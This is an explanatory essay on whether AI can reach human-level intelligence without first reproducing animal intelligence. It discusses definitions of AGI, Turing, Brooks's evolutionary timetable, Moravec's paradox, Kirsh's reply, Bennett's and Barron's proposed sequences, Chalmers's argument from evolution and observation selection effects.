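# Can AI reach human-level intelligence without first passing through animal intelligence?

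## What the question asks

Animals moved about, found food and remembered places for hundreds of millions of years before any of them talked or counted, and the human brain is a modified version of the brains that did these things. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about what this history means for their work. Some favour a stepwise route, in which engineers first build the abilities of simpler animals and then add human abilities to them. Others favour a direct route, in which engineers train a system on things that people have made, mostly text, and never build anything like an animal.

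Whether human-level AI is possible and whether it can be reached only through animal-level stages are separate questions, though writers often confuse them. Evolution, a physical process without foresight, produced human intelligence, which is some reason to think that engineers could produce it too. It is a much weaker reason to think that they must do it the same way, because one success shows that a route is sufficient, not that it is necessary. A person can therefore consistently believe that human-level AI is possible and that it does not require animal-level stages. If every attempt to skip those stages stalled, the failures would fit both the view that the stages are necessary and the view that human-level AI is impossible, so the failures alone would not show which view is right.

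### What counts as human-level

Human-level intelligence is the ability to do the full range of cognitive work that people do, about as well as they do it. A machine that has it is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions differ on whose standard applies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median human level on most "cognitive" tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the comparison altogether, arguing that people vary so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. This may be right as a point about formal theory, but it matters little here, since the gap between a mouse and any healthy adult is far wider than the gap between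 a median adult and a well-educated one.

A disagreement over physical skill matters much more. It affects whether a system that proves new theorems but cannot tidy a kitchen could count as having human-level intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues divide intelligence into ten equally weighted components, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, also break general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. According to *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a system could score 95% on a test of this kind and still lack motor control, a sense of touch or the ability to find its way around a real building. The theorem prover could therefore pass. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Morris and colleagues the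 intermediate position that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for generality, whereas the ability to learn new skills is.

Other writers would not count the theorem prover as having human-level intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises definitions based on "cognitive tasks" because they seem to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion, and so are not really general. *Physical AI* (2026) sets a separate and stricter target called "Physical AGI", a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action in the physical world and can solve unfamiliar practical problems about as well as a capable person.

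The definition of human-level intelligence can decide the answer. Suppose a machine can prove theorems and do every other kind of intellectual work that people do, but has never controlled a body. If the definition covers only cognition, the machine is human-level and shows that AI can reach that level without first passing through animal intelligence. If the definition also includes physical skill, the machine falls short, and the question stays open until some machine can also do physical tasks such as working in a kitchen.

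In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) treat intelligence as cognitive and conclude that present systems already reach the human level. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, their case against requiring a body rests on the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who in later life interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. The example is good evidence that an adult mind can keep working without motor skill. But Hawking had full use of his body as a child, so it is poor evidence that a mind can form without that skill.

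A definition that leaves out the body still includes some of what animals do. Hendrycks and colleagues list a sense of location in an environment and the stable storage of new experience, both of which a rat has. Cleaning the kitchen is also partly a cognitive task, because someone has to see that the pan is still hot, remember where the colander goes and decide what to clear first. A machine might leave the same mess because it has no hands or because it cannot work these things out, but only the second failure counts against it under the cognitive definition.

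### What machines learn from

The main products of the direct route are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, that learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network receives passages from an enormous store of existing writing and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Developers usually train the model further on narrower data and on tasks. Once people are using it, the weights normally stay fixed. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with animal learning, which happens on many time scales at once, from seconds to a lifetime. Learning that continues throughout use is called continual learning.

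Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) give the standard formulation in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. At each step t, the learner is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). It looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Their everyday example is an infant learning to walk, who rolls, crawls and wobbles towards a mature gait rather than starting by copying adults. They say that a system that only observes has trouble telling causes from correlations, while one that learns by acting often needs a very large number of attempts to learn something simple.

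The two routes differ in what the system learns from, not in learning method, since developers of LLMs use both methods. This difference makes embodiment relevant. Embodiment means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and acts on its surroundings. Fellous and colleagues add that sensing and acting must affect each other (what the body does changes what it senses next) and that an embodied system keeps an identity through time. Their definition includes a simulated creature in a simulated pond but excludes a model that has only received text.

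### Turing's two proposals

Both ways of starting date from the beginning of the field. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) ended his paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by asking where to begin if machines were eventually to compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. He wrote that many people thought a very abstract activity, such as chess, would be best. Another approach was to give the machine the best available sense organs and teach it to understand and speak English by pointing things out and naming them, as one does with a child. He did not know which was right and thought both should be tried.

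Earlier in the paper, Turing explained why he wanted a machine that learns. He guessed that a good performance in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, some sixty people would need fifty years to write it by hand. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, like the mind of a child, and educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it, whereas mutations are random.

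The chess and child proposals correspond only partly to the direct and stepwise routes. Turing's child is a human child, and nothing in the proposal requires the machine to reach the level of a fish or mouse first. He also did not think the body mattered much. The machine would have no legs and possibly no eyes, but he cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Keller did have touch and the use of her hands, and her teacher reached her by spelling words into her palm, so her case supports doing without certain senses more than doing without a body. LLMs combine parts of both proposals. They took on abstract material early, as in the chess proposal, but they did so by learning from human language, as the child was supposed to.

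Turing also argued that if a teacher can reach a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the information conveyed cannot exceed the number of them given. A child learning a poem this way would be punished many times. Turing wanted the machine to have an "unemotional" channel as well, such as a language. Pretraining on text is an extreme case of such a channel. Much of the direct route's appeal is that the machine gets the results of human experience without having to repeat the experience.

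### Three strengths of the stepwise claim

People who say that AI must learn from evolution may mean quite different things, and the evidence that would refute them differs accordingly.

The strong version is that AI has to repeat the stages in order. The roboticist Rodney Brooks comes closest to this view, arguing from how long evolution took at each stage. A single human-level system that had skipped a stage, or gone through two in the wrong order, would refute it. Weaker evidence against it could come sooner. For example, a machine that does algebra before it can walk over rough ground has acquired a late ability before an early one. A defender of the strong version would then have to show either that the machine's algebra is not a genuine ability or that progress from there soon stops.

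In the middle version, AI must have the animal competences but may acquire them at any point. A machine that learned to read before it learned to walk would therefore refute the strong version but not this one. Only a human-level system that still lacked one of the supposedly necessary competences would refute the middle version. Fellous and colleagues hold a similar view. They observe that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and they hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. The observation is correct but gives the hypothesis little support, since all those agents also have cells and a metabolism, and few people think that a machine needs these.

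The middle version becomes true by definition, and so uninteresting, if human-level intelligence includes physical skill. Any human-level machine must then be able to move about and handle objects because people can, and this follows without any appeal to evolution. The same thing happens if whatever bodiless systems achieve is discounted. Fellous and colleagues suggest that embodiment may be the key to getting from "simulated" general intelligence, which LLMs may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. If no performance by a system without a body could ever count as actual, no experiment could test the claim. To make it testable, a defender has to name in advance some cognitive task that systems without the animal competence will keep failing.

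The weak version is the claim that animals are a useful guide to building AI, whether or not they are a necessary one. For example, Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture with one component that learns by observation, another that learns by action, and a controller that switches between them, as children and animals seem to do. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, draw on cells and embryos for five design principles that they think may help engineers, including the continuous rebuilding of abilities and the exploitation of physical constraints. No single machine could refute the weak version, but it would be undermined by a long record of designs borrowed from animals doing no better than other designs given the same data and computing. Nearly everyone could accept the weak version, including people who work on LLMs, so evidence for it does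 not support the other two versions.

### Branches and intermediate levels

The question assumes that intelligence develops in stages. Biologists describe evolution as a branching tree and reject the familiar picture of a ladder, with worms near the bottom, then fish, rats, cats and monkeys, and people at the top. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* gives the modern view that every living species is at the end of its own line. Russ Dewey (2007) explains in a psychology textbook that no cat descended from a rat and no human from a chimpanzee, so there is no reason to expect a slightly cleverer rat to think like a cat. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that was neither, and both lines have changed since they split.

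Diagrams of evolutionary trees encourage the error of reading the species along the edge as each other's ancestors, which *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* calls "ladder thinking". *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* prints a tree whose right-hand edge runs from sponges up to humans, and warns that the vertical order is arbitrary. One could draw the same tree with any other species at the top.

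Although evolution forms a tree, some innovations came before others along any one line of descent, and that same work tries to reconstruct the order for the line that led to humans. The strong version can therefore be corrected to a claim about the order in which human ancestors acquired their competences. Those ancestors are extinct, so researchers can't test their behaviour and instead infer it from fossils and living relatives. If many branches share an ability, their common ancestor probably had it, so a living mouse can be evidence about an early stage of human evolution even though it is not itself that stage.

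Researchers disagree about whether one can still speak of higher and lower levels. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to two critics of the ladder, defends a modified idea of levels, with growing complexity as a sign of evolutionary progress. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* disputes what it calls the dominant assumption in comparative psychology, that intelligence is a general capacity which varies by degrees across the whole evolutionary tree. If intelligence were one quantity, "mouse-level AI" would have a plain meaning. Pezzulo and Levin give a reason to doubt that it is. An animal's abilities extend along several dimensions, such as how far away its goals lie in space and how far ahead in time, and these need not rise together. A honey bee may navigate over a large area while its goals reach only a short way into the future. One machine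 could match the bee's navigation and plan years ahead, while another could plan as briefly as the bee and navigate badly. Calling either machine "insect-level" would not show which of these abilities it has.

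## The argument that AI must follow evolution's order

Rodney Brooks made the best-known argument for this view in *Intelligence without Representation*, a paper he finished in 1987 and published in 1991. Most AI researchers then worked from the top down, giving a program a symbolic description of a problem and having it search for a solution. Brooks wanted to start with simple mobile robots that could cope with ordinary surroundings, then add abilities in layers. He based part of his argument on the timetable of evolution.

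### Brooks's timetable

By his dates, single-celled life appeared 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Insects followed 450 million years ago, mammals 250 million and primates 120 million. The immediate predecessors of the great apes appeared 18 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. He put agriculture at 19,000 years ago, earlier than most archaeologists would, and writing at less than 5,000. His date for humans is also early. It fits the first members of the genus *Homo*, whose brains were about half the size of ours, but our own species is only about 300,000 years old.

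The argument has five steps:

1. Evolution produced moving and perceiving long before it produced reason and language.
2. Moving and perceiving also took far longer to evolve.
3. Whatever took evolution longer is harder to build.
4. Moving and perceiving are therefore the hard part of intelligence, and reason, language and expert knowledge are fairly simple once they are in place.
5. Reason and language depend on moving and perceiving, so researchers should build complete simple creatures first and work upward.

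If reason were the easy part, an engineer might sensibly build it first. AI has to follow evolution's order only if reason depends on the older abilities. Brooks (1991) says in *Intelligence Without Reason* that it does, calling those abilities "a necessary basis" for higher intellect. One of his reasons is that symbols get their meaning from contact with the world. Another is that a designer who starts with reasoning has to guess what the senses will eventually supply, and if the guess is wrong, the program solves problems that never come up. This second point was a fair complaint about programs whose symbols people had chosen by hand. It has less force against a system that learns its own internal categories from data, although such a system can still learn from the wrong data.

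Elsewhere in the same paper, Brooks is more cautious. He writes that the way humans are organised is by definition sufficient for intelligence, but that nobody knows whether it is necessary, so neither side can assume it is. He also warns that because evolution patched animals together from earlier working systems, brains probably contain leftovers, as digestive systems and skeletons do, and copying them could be a distraction. These remarks are compatible with the "necessary basis" claim if AI needs the animal abilities but not the animal wiring. Even so, the timetable cannot show which parts of the history were essential.

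### What the choice of clock does

By Brooks's dates, humans have existed for 2.5 million of the 3.5 billion years since life began, or about 0.07%. But most of that time passed before there were any animals. The first vertebrates appeared 2.95 billion years after the first cells, 84% of the total, and much of what evolved in between was cell machinery, such as metabolism, gene copying and the nucleus. A robot needs none of this, so the time evolution took doesn't measure how difficult each part of intelligence is.

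Starting the clock with animals fits the question better. The Cambrian period, when most of the major animal groups first appear as fossils, began about 540 million years ago. From that point, the human share is 0.46%, more than six times as large. Later starting points raise it further. The dates in this table are Brooks's, except for the Cambrian.

| Clock starts with | Years ago | Human share of the time since | Years before humans for each year since |
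|---|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.5 billion | 0.07% | 1,399 |
| Cambrian period | 540 million | 0.46% | 215 |
| First mammals | 250 million | 1.0% | 99 |
| First primates | 120 million | 2.1% | 47 |
| Predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 14% | 6 |

Humans come late whichever starting point is used, but the contrast shrinks from more than a thousand to one to six to one. The right starting point depends on which parts of intelligence one thinks had yet to evolve. Someone who believes that a mouse already has the essentials should count from the first mammals. Counting in generations instead of years widens the contrast, and is arguably better because selection acts once per generation. At 25 years per generation, 2.5 million years is 100,000 human generations, while a small animal that breeds every year goes through that many in 100,000 years.

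The same dates can also support the opposite conclusion, that reason is the hard part. If reason is simple once an animal can move and perceive, it should have appeared soon after animals could do both. Yet mammals ran, climbed and found food for 99% of their history before humans appeared, and only one of their many lines produced language. Brooks could answer that the foundation was incomplete until apes had skilled hands and a complicated social life. But unless he can say in advance what a complete foundation consists of, the foundation counts as complete only once reason appears, which makes it true by definition that reason follows quickly.

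### Time and difficulty

The step from time to difficulty is the weakest in the argument. Population genetics shows why. Suppose a favourable mutation arises with probability μ per gene copy per generation, in a population of N animals that each carry two copies. About 2Nμ new copies then appear in each generation. Most die out by chance even though they are useful. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a mutation with a small advantage s survives with a probability of about 2s. The average wait for one that survives is therefore roughly

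T ≈ 1 / (2Nμ × 2s) = 1 / (4Nμs) generations.

Only μ, the mutation probability, reflects how hard the change is to find. With 10,000 animals, a μ of one in a hundred million and an advantage of 1%, the wait is 250,000 generations. If the advantage is 0.01%, the wait for the same mutation is 25 million generations. This applies to each of the many mutations a complex ability takes. Language may have come late because few animals had any use for its early forms, rather than because the mutations were hard to find. Weak selection could also have delayed some of the older abilities.

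Some of the delay may also have had little to do with brains. Oxygen was scarce in the air for about the first half of the Earth's history, rose around 2.4 billion years ago, and probably rose again before or during the Cambrian. Large, active animals need a lot of oxygen, and many geologists think a shortage in the air and sea held them back, though they disagree about how much. If it did, this weakens the argument that counts time from the first cells much more than the one that counts from the Cambrian.

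Luck is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern. Suppose two abilities each depend on one rare event, with the same average wait. The probability that the first takes at least r times as long as the second is 1/(1 + r). This is about 0.5% for the Cambrian ratio of 215, so luck alone would be a poor explanation there, but 14% for the great-ape ratio of 6, which is unremarkable.

Agriculture and writing are different because people invented them and taught them to others, rather than evolving them through natural selection. The first people to write had much the same brains as their grandparents who did not. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh made this point in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), a reply published alongside Brooks's paper. He suggests that the higher mental skills might have taken so little time compared with motor skills because cultural transmission is much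 faster than genetic transmission. If he is right, the length of the last stage is no guide to how hard the skills were.

Brooks's dates do support the more modest conclusion that the human brain is an ape brain with a limited number of alterations, since selection can change only a limited number of genes in a few hundred thousand generations. The step from ape to human was small in this sense, but only because there was already an ape brain to alter. An engineer without one cannot take the same step, and their shortest way to language may start somewhere else.

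### Moravec's paradox and the remaining step

Hans Moravec, another roboticist, drew his evidence from what computers could do rather than from the length of geological periods. In *Mind Children* (1988) he observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because hundreds of millions of years of selection have made people extremely good at them, though people are unaware of how they do it. Abstract thought, in his view, feels hard because it is recent and people do it badly, so a machine does not have to be very good at it to match them.

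Early robots bore out the observation. Brooks recalls that Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, and the Cart, which Moravec worked on at Stanford, were extremely slow, even with the largest computers available and in surroundings arranged for them. Perception and building an internal model took up most of the computing time, while planning took comparatively little. Shadows confused the Cart as they moved with the sun.

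Another possible explanation for the paradox is that programmers of that period wrote out by hand what the machine should do. They could state the rules of checkers because they knew them consciously, but nobody can state the rules for recognising a chair. Perception may therefore have been hard to program because people cannot describe how they do it, whether or not it took long to evolve. If so, systems that learn from examples should do much better at perception than hand-written programs did, whereas learning should help less if perception is hard in itself.

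The paradox also fits badly with another of Moravec's claims, that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. The checkers programs played well without such knowledge, so at least some reasoning does not need it. They had acquired an ability that evolved late without the earlier ones. Moravec could reply that checkers is a closed world with a few exact rules, and that general reasoning about an open world is different. That is plausible, but it narrows his claim and leaves open how much reasoning depends on sensorimotor knowledge.

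Thirty-five years later, Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, revived the argument in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They say that the basic ingredients of intelligence (adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalise from few observations) already exist in some form in animals' sensorimotor circuits. They quote Moravec's remark that abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. From this they conclude that most of the work towards general AI lies in matching animals' perception and movement, and that the step from there to human level would be "considerably smaller".

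They suggest doing this incrementally, guided by evolutionary history. A system would first move towards food and away from threats, as almost all animals do. Designers would then add the ability to combine sight with smell, tell food from danger, return to places it had been, and weigh rewards against risks. They also argue that animals quickly evolve the motor skills needed in a new environment, which suggests that the core skills are a solid foundation. A system that faithfully reproduced one species might therefore be easy to adapt to reproduce others, even humans.

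This last inference goes further than the evidence. Rapid adaptation to new environments shows that existing motor skills are easy to modify, but not that language or mathematics is a modification of the same kind. Mice have had the shared ingredients all along, and no rodent has developed anything close to language or mathematics. Moravec's date for abstract thought can't show that the step is small unless we again infer difficulty from how long evolution took.

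The paper's stronger argument does not depend on dates. Neuroscientists mostly study rats, mice and monkeys, and have large and growing collections of recordings of these animals' brains and behaviour. Someone who wants to copy a working design should start where there is the most data about it. This supports using animals as a guide, which is the weak version of the stepwise claim. Most of the paper claims no more than this, since it presents the incremental route as a natural approach and the study of brains as a way to speed AI up.

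### Kirsh's reply

Kirsh mainly disputes the claim that most intelligent activity needs no concepts. He reads Brooks as suggesting that as much as 97% of human activity runs on the kind of control mechanisms that even insects have. If so, a machine that could move and perceive would need little else. Kirsh accepts that such mechanisms can do a surprising amount. He calls jigsaw puzzles, for example, perceptually hard but intellectually simple. Someone doing one seldom needs to plan, because one correct placement never spoils another, and a trained eye can pick out the corner that matters without taking in the whole shape of every piece.

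Other activities depend on things that nobody can see at the time. Kirsh lists five kinds:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict;
- responding to what lies beyond the senses, such as a danger that has not yet arrived;
- seeing a situation from no particular viewpoint, as when following a recipe or taking advice;
- solving problems, such as how much paper it takes to wrap a package;
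- creative activity, including much of language.

His example is making tea for guests. Simple control loops can handle pouring and stirring, but getting out enough cups requires keeping in mind how many people are coming, and stacking them on a tray requires thinking about the walk to the parlour.

Kirsh thinks such activities require concepts. Having a concept includes recognising what several objects share and being able to apply the concept to new ones. Someone with the concept *red* can grasp that an apple or a tin of paint could be red, and someone who can think that 5 is prime can also think that it comes after 4. Because concepts can be recombined, a limited number of them yields an enormous number of thoughts.

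A controller without concepts must handle each kind of object separately. Kirsh imagines a robot that finds cola cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny curved surface. Those cues don't help it find a coffee cup, so the designer must add another layer for cups and another for each new kind of object. The designer could instead give the robot a table that matches every object to a grip. Suppose the right grip depends on five properties, such as shape, weight and texture, and each can take ten values. The table then needs 10⁵ = 100,000 entries, and a sixth property raises that to a million. A system that represents each property separately needs to distinguish only 50 values, or 60 with the sixth property, but it also needs a way to compute the grip from them.

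Choosing what to do raises a similar problem. A simple creature can act on its strongest need, eating when it is more hungry than thirsty. A household robot asked to make a midnight snack would have to weigh taste, diet, appearance and effort, and Kirsh argues that no fixed ranking of needs can do this. He also contrasts the robot with a radio repairman, who reasons about the cause of a fault when the usual adjustments fail. In the same situation, the robot can only try a simpler behaviour or give up.

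Kirsh thus gives reasons to think that the step to human intelligence is not small. He also thinks that chimpanzees certainly have concepts and that dogs may have elements of them. If so, concepts probably began to evolve long before humans did, so the short time humans have existed can't show that concepts were easy to evolve.

In reply to Kirsh, Brooks denied rejecting all representation. He objected to central, symbolic descriptions of the world but allowed partial models that serve particular tasks. His example was Toto, a robot that mapped landmarks in an office and used the map to plan routes, without a central store or symbols to manipulate. Toto meets part of Kirsh's challenge, since it acts on places it cannot currently see. It does not meet the demand for concepts, because the parts of its map cannot be recombined into new thoughts about other things.

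Brooks also expected thought and consciousness to emerge as robots dealt with more complex surroundings, without anyone programming them in, though he presented this as a feeling rather than a result. He conceded that nobody yet knew whether his approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems, and rightly added that the same was true of symbolic AI. His laboratory had tried once to have a robot acquire entirely new behaviours, using simulated evolution, and had failed.

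The best answer for Brooks's side is that Kirsh disputes only half of the argument. Kirsh himself says that the five kinds of activity all rest on reliable control systems. He shows that reason needs more than these systems, but not that it can do without them. Someone could accept everything he says about concepts and still think a robot should learn to move first.

Brooks's side soon stopped following evolution's order in practice. Brooks echoed Kirsh's title in *From earwigs to humans* (1997). A year later Kemp, Marjanović and colleagues (1998), working with Brooks, took human beings as their model and built a humanoid robot. They kept the emphasis on bodies and added development and social interaction, but they went from insect-like machines to a human-like one without building reptile-like or mouse-like ones in between.

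### Two proposed sequences

Max Bennett, an independent researcher, proposes that intelligence evolved through five "breakthroughs" on the way from early animals to humans. In *Five Breakthroughs* (2021), he groups changes in the brain with the new behaviour they made possible. His book *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023) calls the breakthroughs, in order, steering, reinforcing, simulating, mentalizing and speaking.

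Steering means classing things as good or bad and turning towards the good and away from the bad. Bennett places it in the earliest bilaterians, animals with a left and a right side, some 600 million years ago. The main evidence from living animals comes from the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons and finds food by turning more often when the smell gets weaker. Since very different bilaterians steer in similar ways, their common ancestor probably did too.

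Reinforcing, which Bennett assigns to the first vertebrates about 500 million years ago, is reinforcement learning. In the standard model, the animal keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward to expect from each state s, and learns from the error in it:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the next state and, as before, r is the reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. A positive δ means things went better than expected, which strengthens whatever the animal just did. In monkeys, neurons that release dopamine fire in a pattern close to δ. Lampreys, jawless fish whose line split from ours around 500 million years ago, have similar basal ganglia, a set of brain structures that dopamine acts on. The dating is based on this shared anatomy.

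Simulating lets an animal try out an action in its head before taking it. Bennett links this ability to the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. Rats sometimes stop at a fork in a maze and look each way. When they do, cells in the hippocampus that normally mark the rat's position fire as if it were running down one path or the other. This is good evidence that rats represent paths they have not yet taken, but weaker evidence that the ability began with mammals, since some birds that store food also seem to plan ahead without a layered neocortex.

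Mentalizing, which Bennett credits to early primates, adds a model of one's own mind and the minds of other animals. It would help an animal learn skills by watching others and predict what a rival will do. The evidence comes from new areas in the primate frontal cortex and from tests of what apes and monkeys understand about others, though researchers interpret those tests differently. The last step, speaking, is unique to humans. Apes trained to use signs learned many of them but nothing like human grammar. Bennett attributes this difference less to a new brain structure than to instincts that help children learn language, such as taking turns and attending to the same thing as someone else.

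The dating is tentative throughout. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (Bennett, 2021), a companion paper, proposes 13 hypotheses about which abilities appeared when, based on comparative psychology and neuroscience. Bennett treats complex human faculties as likely to have grown out of simpler prototypes in simpler brains. That is a reasonable assumption about evolution, which can only modify what already exists, but engineers don't have that restriction.

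In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) divide the history of cognition by changes in the computational architecture of nervous systems that altered what could evolve next, rather than by changes in behaviour. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*, which applies their scheme to lab-grown brain tissue, defines an architecture by its basic operations, representations, memory and control flow. Control flow, meaning how the parts of the system influence and coordinate one another, matters most for what can evolve.

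The five architectures are decentralised, centralised, recurrent, laminated and reflective. In a decentralised system, such as a jellyfish's nerve net, signals coordinate the body without passing through any one place. A centralised system, as in many worms, brings information from different senses together and can select one action for the whole animal. In a recurrent system, as in insect brains, activity loops back to earlier stages, so what just happened can affect how the animal handles what is happening now. A laminated system, as in mammals, has many recurrent circuits in parallel layers, which can process the same information in different ways and compare the results. A reflective system can redirect its own flow of information to suit the task, and humans are the clearest case.

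The evidence is mostly the anatomy of living nervous systems, combined with reasoning about what each kind of wiring can compute. Barron and colleagues allow that an architecture could have spread because it was efficient or robust, rather than because it made animals cleverer, and that new kinds of cognition then became possible as a side effect. This account includes a mechanism, so it explains better than a list of dates why one stage had to precede another.

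The two sequences do not match. Bennett starts with animals that already have a simple brain and ends with language, while Barron and colleagues' architectural scheme starts earlier and ends with control over one's own processing. Bennett also places a major step, mentalizing, between rats and monkeys, but the architectural scheme groups them together as animals with laminated brains. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) divides early history in a third way, by structural complexity, and argues that research has concentrated too much on systems that already resemble animal nervous systems. An engineer told to follow evolution's order would therefore have to choose which of these sequences to follow.

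Neither sequence shows that its order is necessary for AI. Bennett traces a single line of descent, so his evidence cannot show whether the order was required or just happened. Barron and colleagues do argue that later architectures depended on earlier ones, but their argument is about evolution, where every intermediate animal had to survive and breed, and each new architecture had to arise by small changes to the last one. An AI designer can include loops and layers from the beginning.

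Machines have already departed from Bennett's order, and arguably from the architectural one. The chess programs of the 1950s chose moves by searching through possible futures, a narrow form of simulating, without having learned anything by trial and error. They needed a way to judge whether an imagined position was good, and their programmers wrote it by hand. So simulation does depend on evaluation, as Bennett's order suggests, but the evaluation need not come from reinforcement. Language models are a less clear exception to the architectural sequence. Zador and colleagues point out that these models process text with large networks in which information flows only forward, with no recurrent loops. But a language model also takes each word it produces as input before choosing the next, which is a kind of loop outside the network. Whether this skips the recurrent stage or reaches it in another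 way depends on how strictly one defines the stage.

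## Whether evolution shows that human-level intelligence can be built

Many writers have argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

### The argument and its two claims

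The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduces the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers concludes that there will be human-level AI before long, by which he means within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents this. A critic might reply that evolution had supernatural help or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers therefore adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes this has to reject the first premise, not the second.

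The second premise makes two claims, one about possibility and one about time. The claim about possibility is well supported. If the brain is a physical system, then matter can be arranged to have human intelligence, and making another such arrangement would break no law of nature. Evolution built brains from living cells, however, so this argument does not yet cover computers. Chalmers separately argues that a detailed enough simulation of a brain would behave as the brain does. He adds that AI need not run on an ordinary computer. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks brains exploit quantum processes that such a computer cannot simulate, but an engineer might build a machine that exploits them too. The remaining objection is that some non-physical part of the mind affects behaviour. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he does not consider the question entirely settled.

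The claim about time has much less support. Chalmers thought in 2010 that human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, and that its arrival within thirty years would surprise him. Neither estimate follows from the premises, which contain no information about how fast engineers work or which route they take. Chalmers lists brain simulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program by hand, and doubts only the last. The argument is therefore equally compatible with the stepwise and the direct route.

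Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution to a forecast about AI. The first is that evolution produced intelligence, so the problem is not extremely difficult and engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that engineers could produce intelligence by simulating evolution on fast computers. Both arguments require that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve.

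The first version also assumes that if evolution achieved something without great luck, engineers can too. In his talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's difficulty as an upper bound on ours, since people can plan and use theory. People also have fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which evolution never produced. But every bacterium builds copies of itself from materials it finds around it, and no engineer has made a machine that does the same. Shulman and Bostrom accept that confidence in engineers has to rest on something other than the evolutionary argument.

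### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Intelligence could be exceedingly hard to evolve even though it evolved on Earth. If it evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the intelligent beings on that planet will still look back on a history in which evolution produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can only be collected where there are observers.

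Suppose there are a million planets with life, and two hypotheses about how often intelligence evolves on them. If intelligence is easy, it evolves on one planet in ten, which makes 100,000 civilisations. If it is hard, it evolves on one in 100,000, which makes ten. Every civilisation has the same number of members, and we think the hypotheses are equally likely before looking at any evidence. We then notice that intelligence evolved on Earth.

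Observers can only find themselves on planets where observers evolved, so Earth is not a random pick from the million planets. A random pick would be 10,000 times more likely to have intelligent life if intelligence is easy to evolve than if it is hard.

Philosophers have proposed two rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Every member of that class finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this is easy or hard, so the observation doesn't favour either hypothesis. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers in your situation, so you multiply each hypothesis's probability by the number of such observers. This restores the 10,000 to 1 ratio.

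| Way of reasoning | Weight if easy | Weight if hard | Probability that intelligence is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth as a random planet with life | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 99.99% |
| Self-sampling | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Self-indication | 100,000 | 10 | 99.99% |

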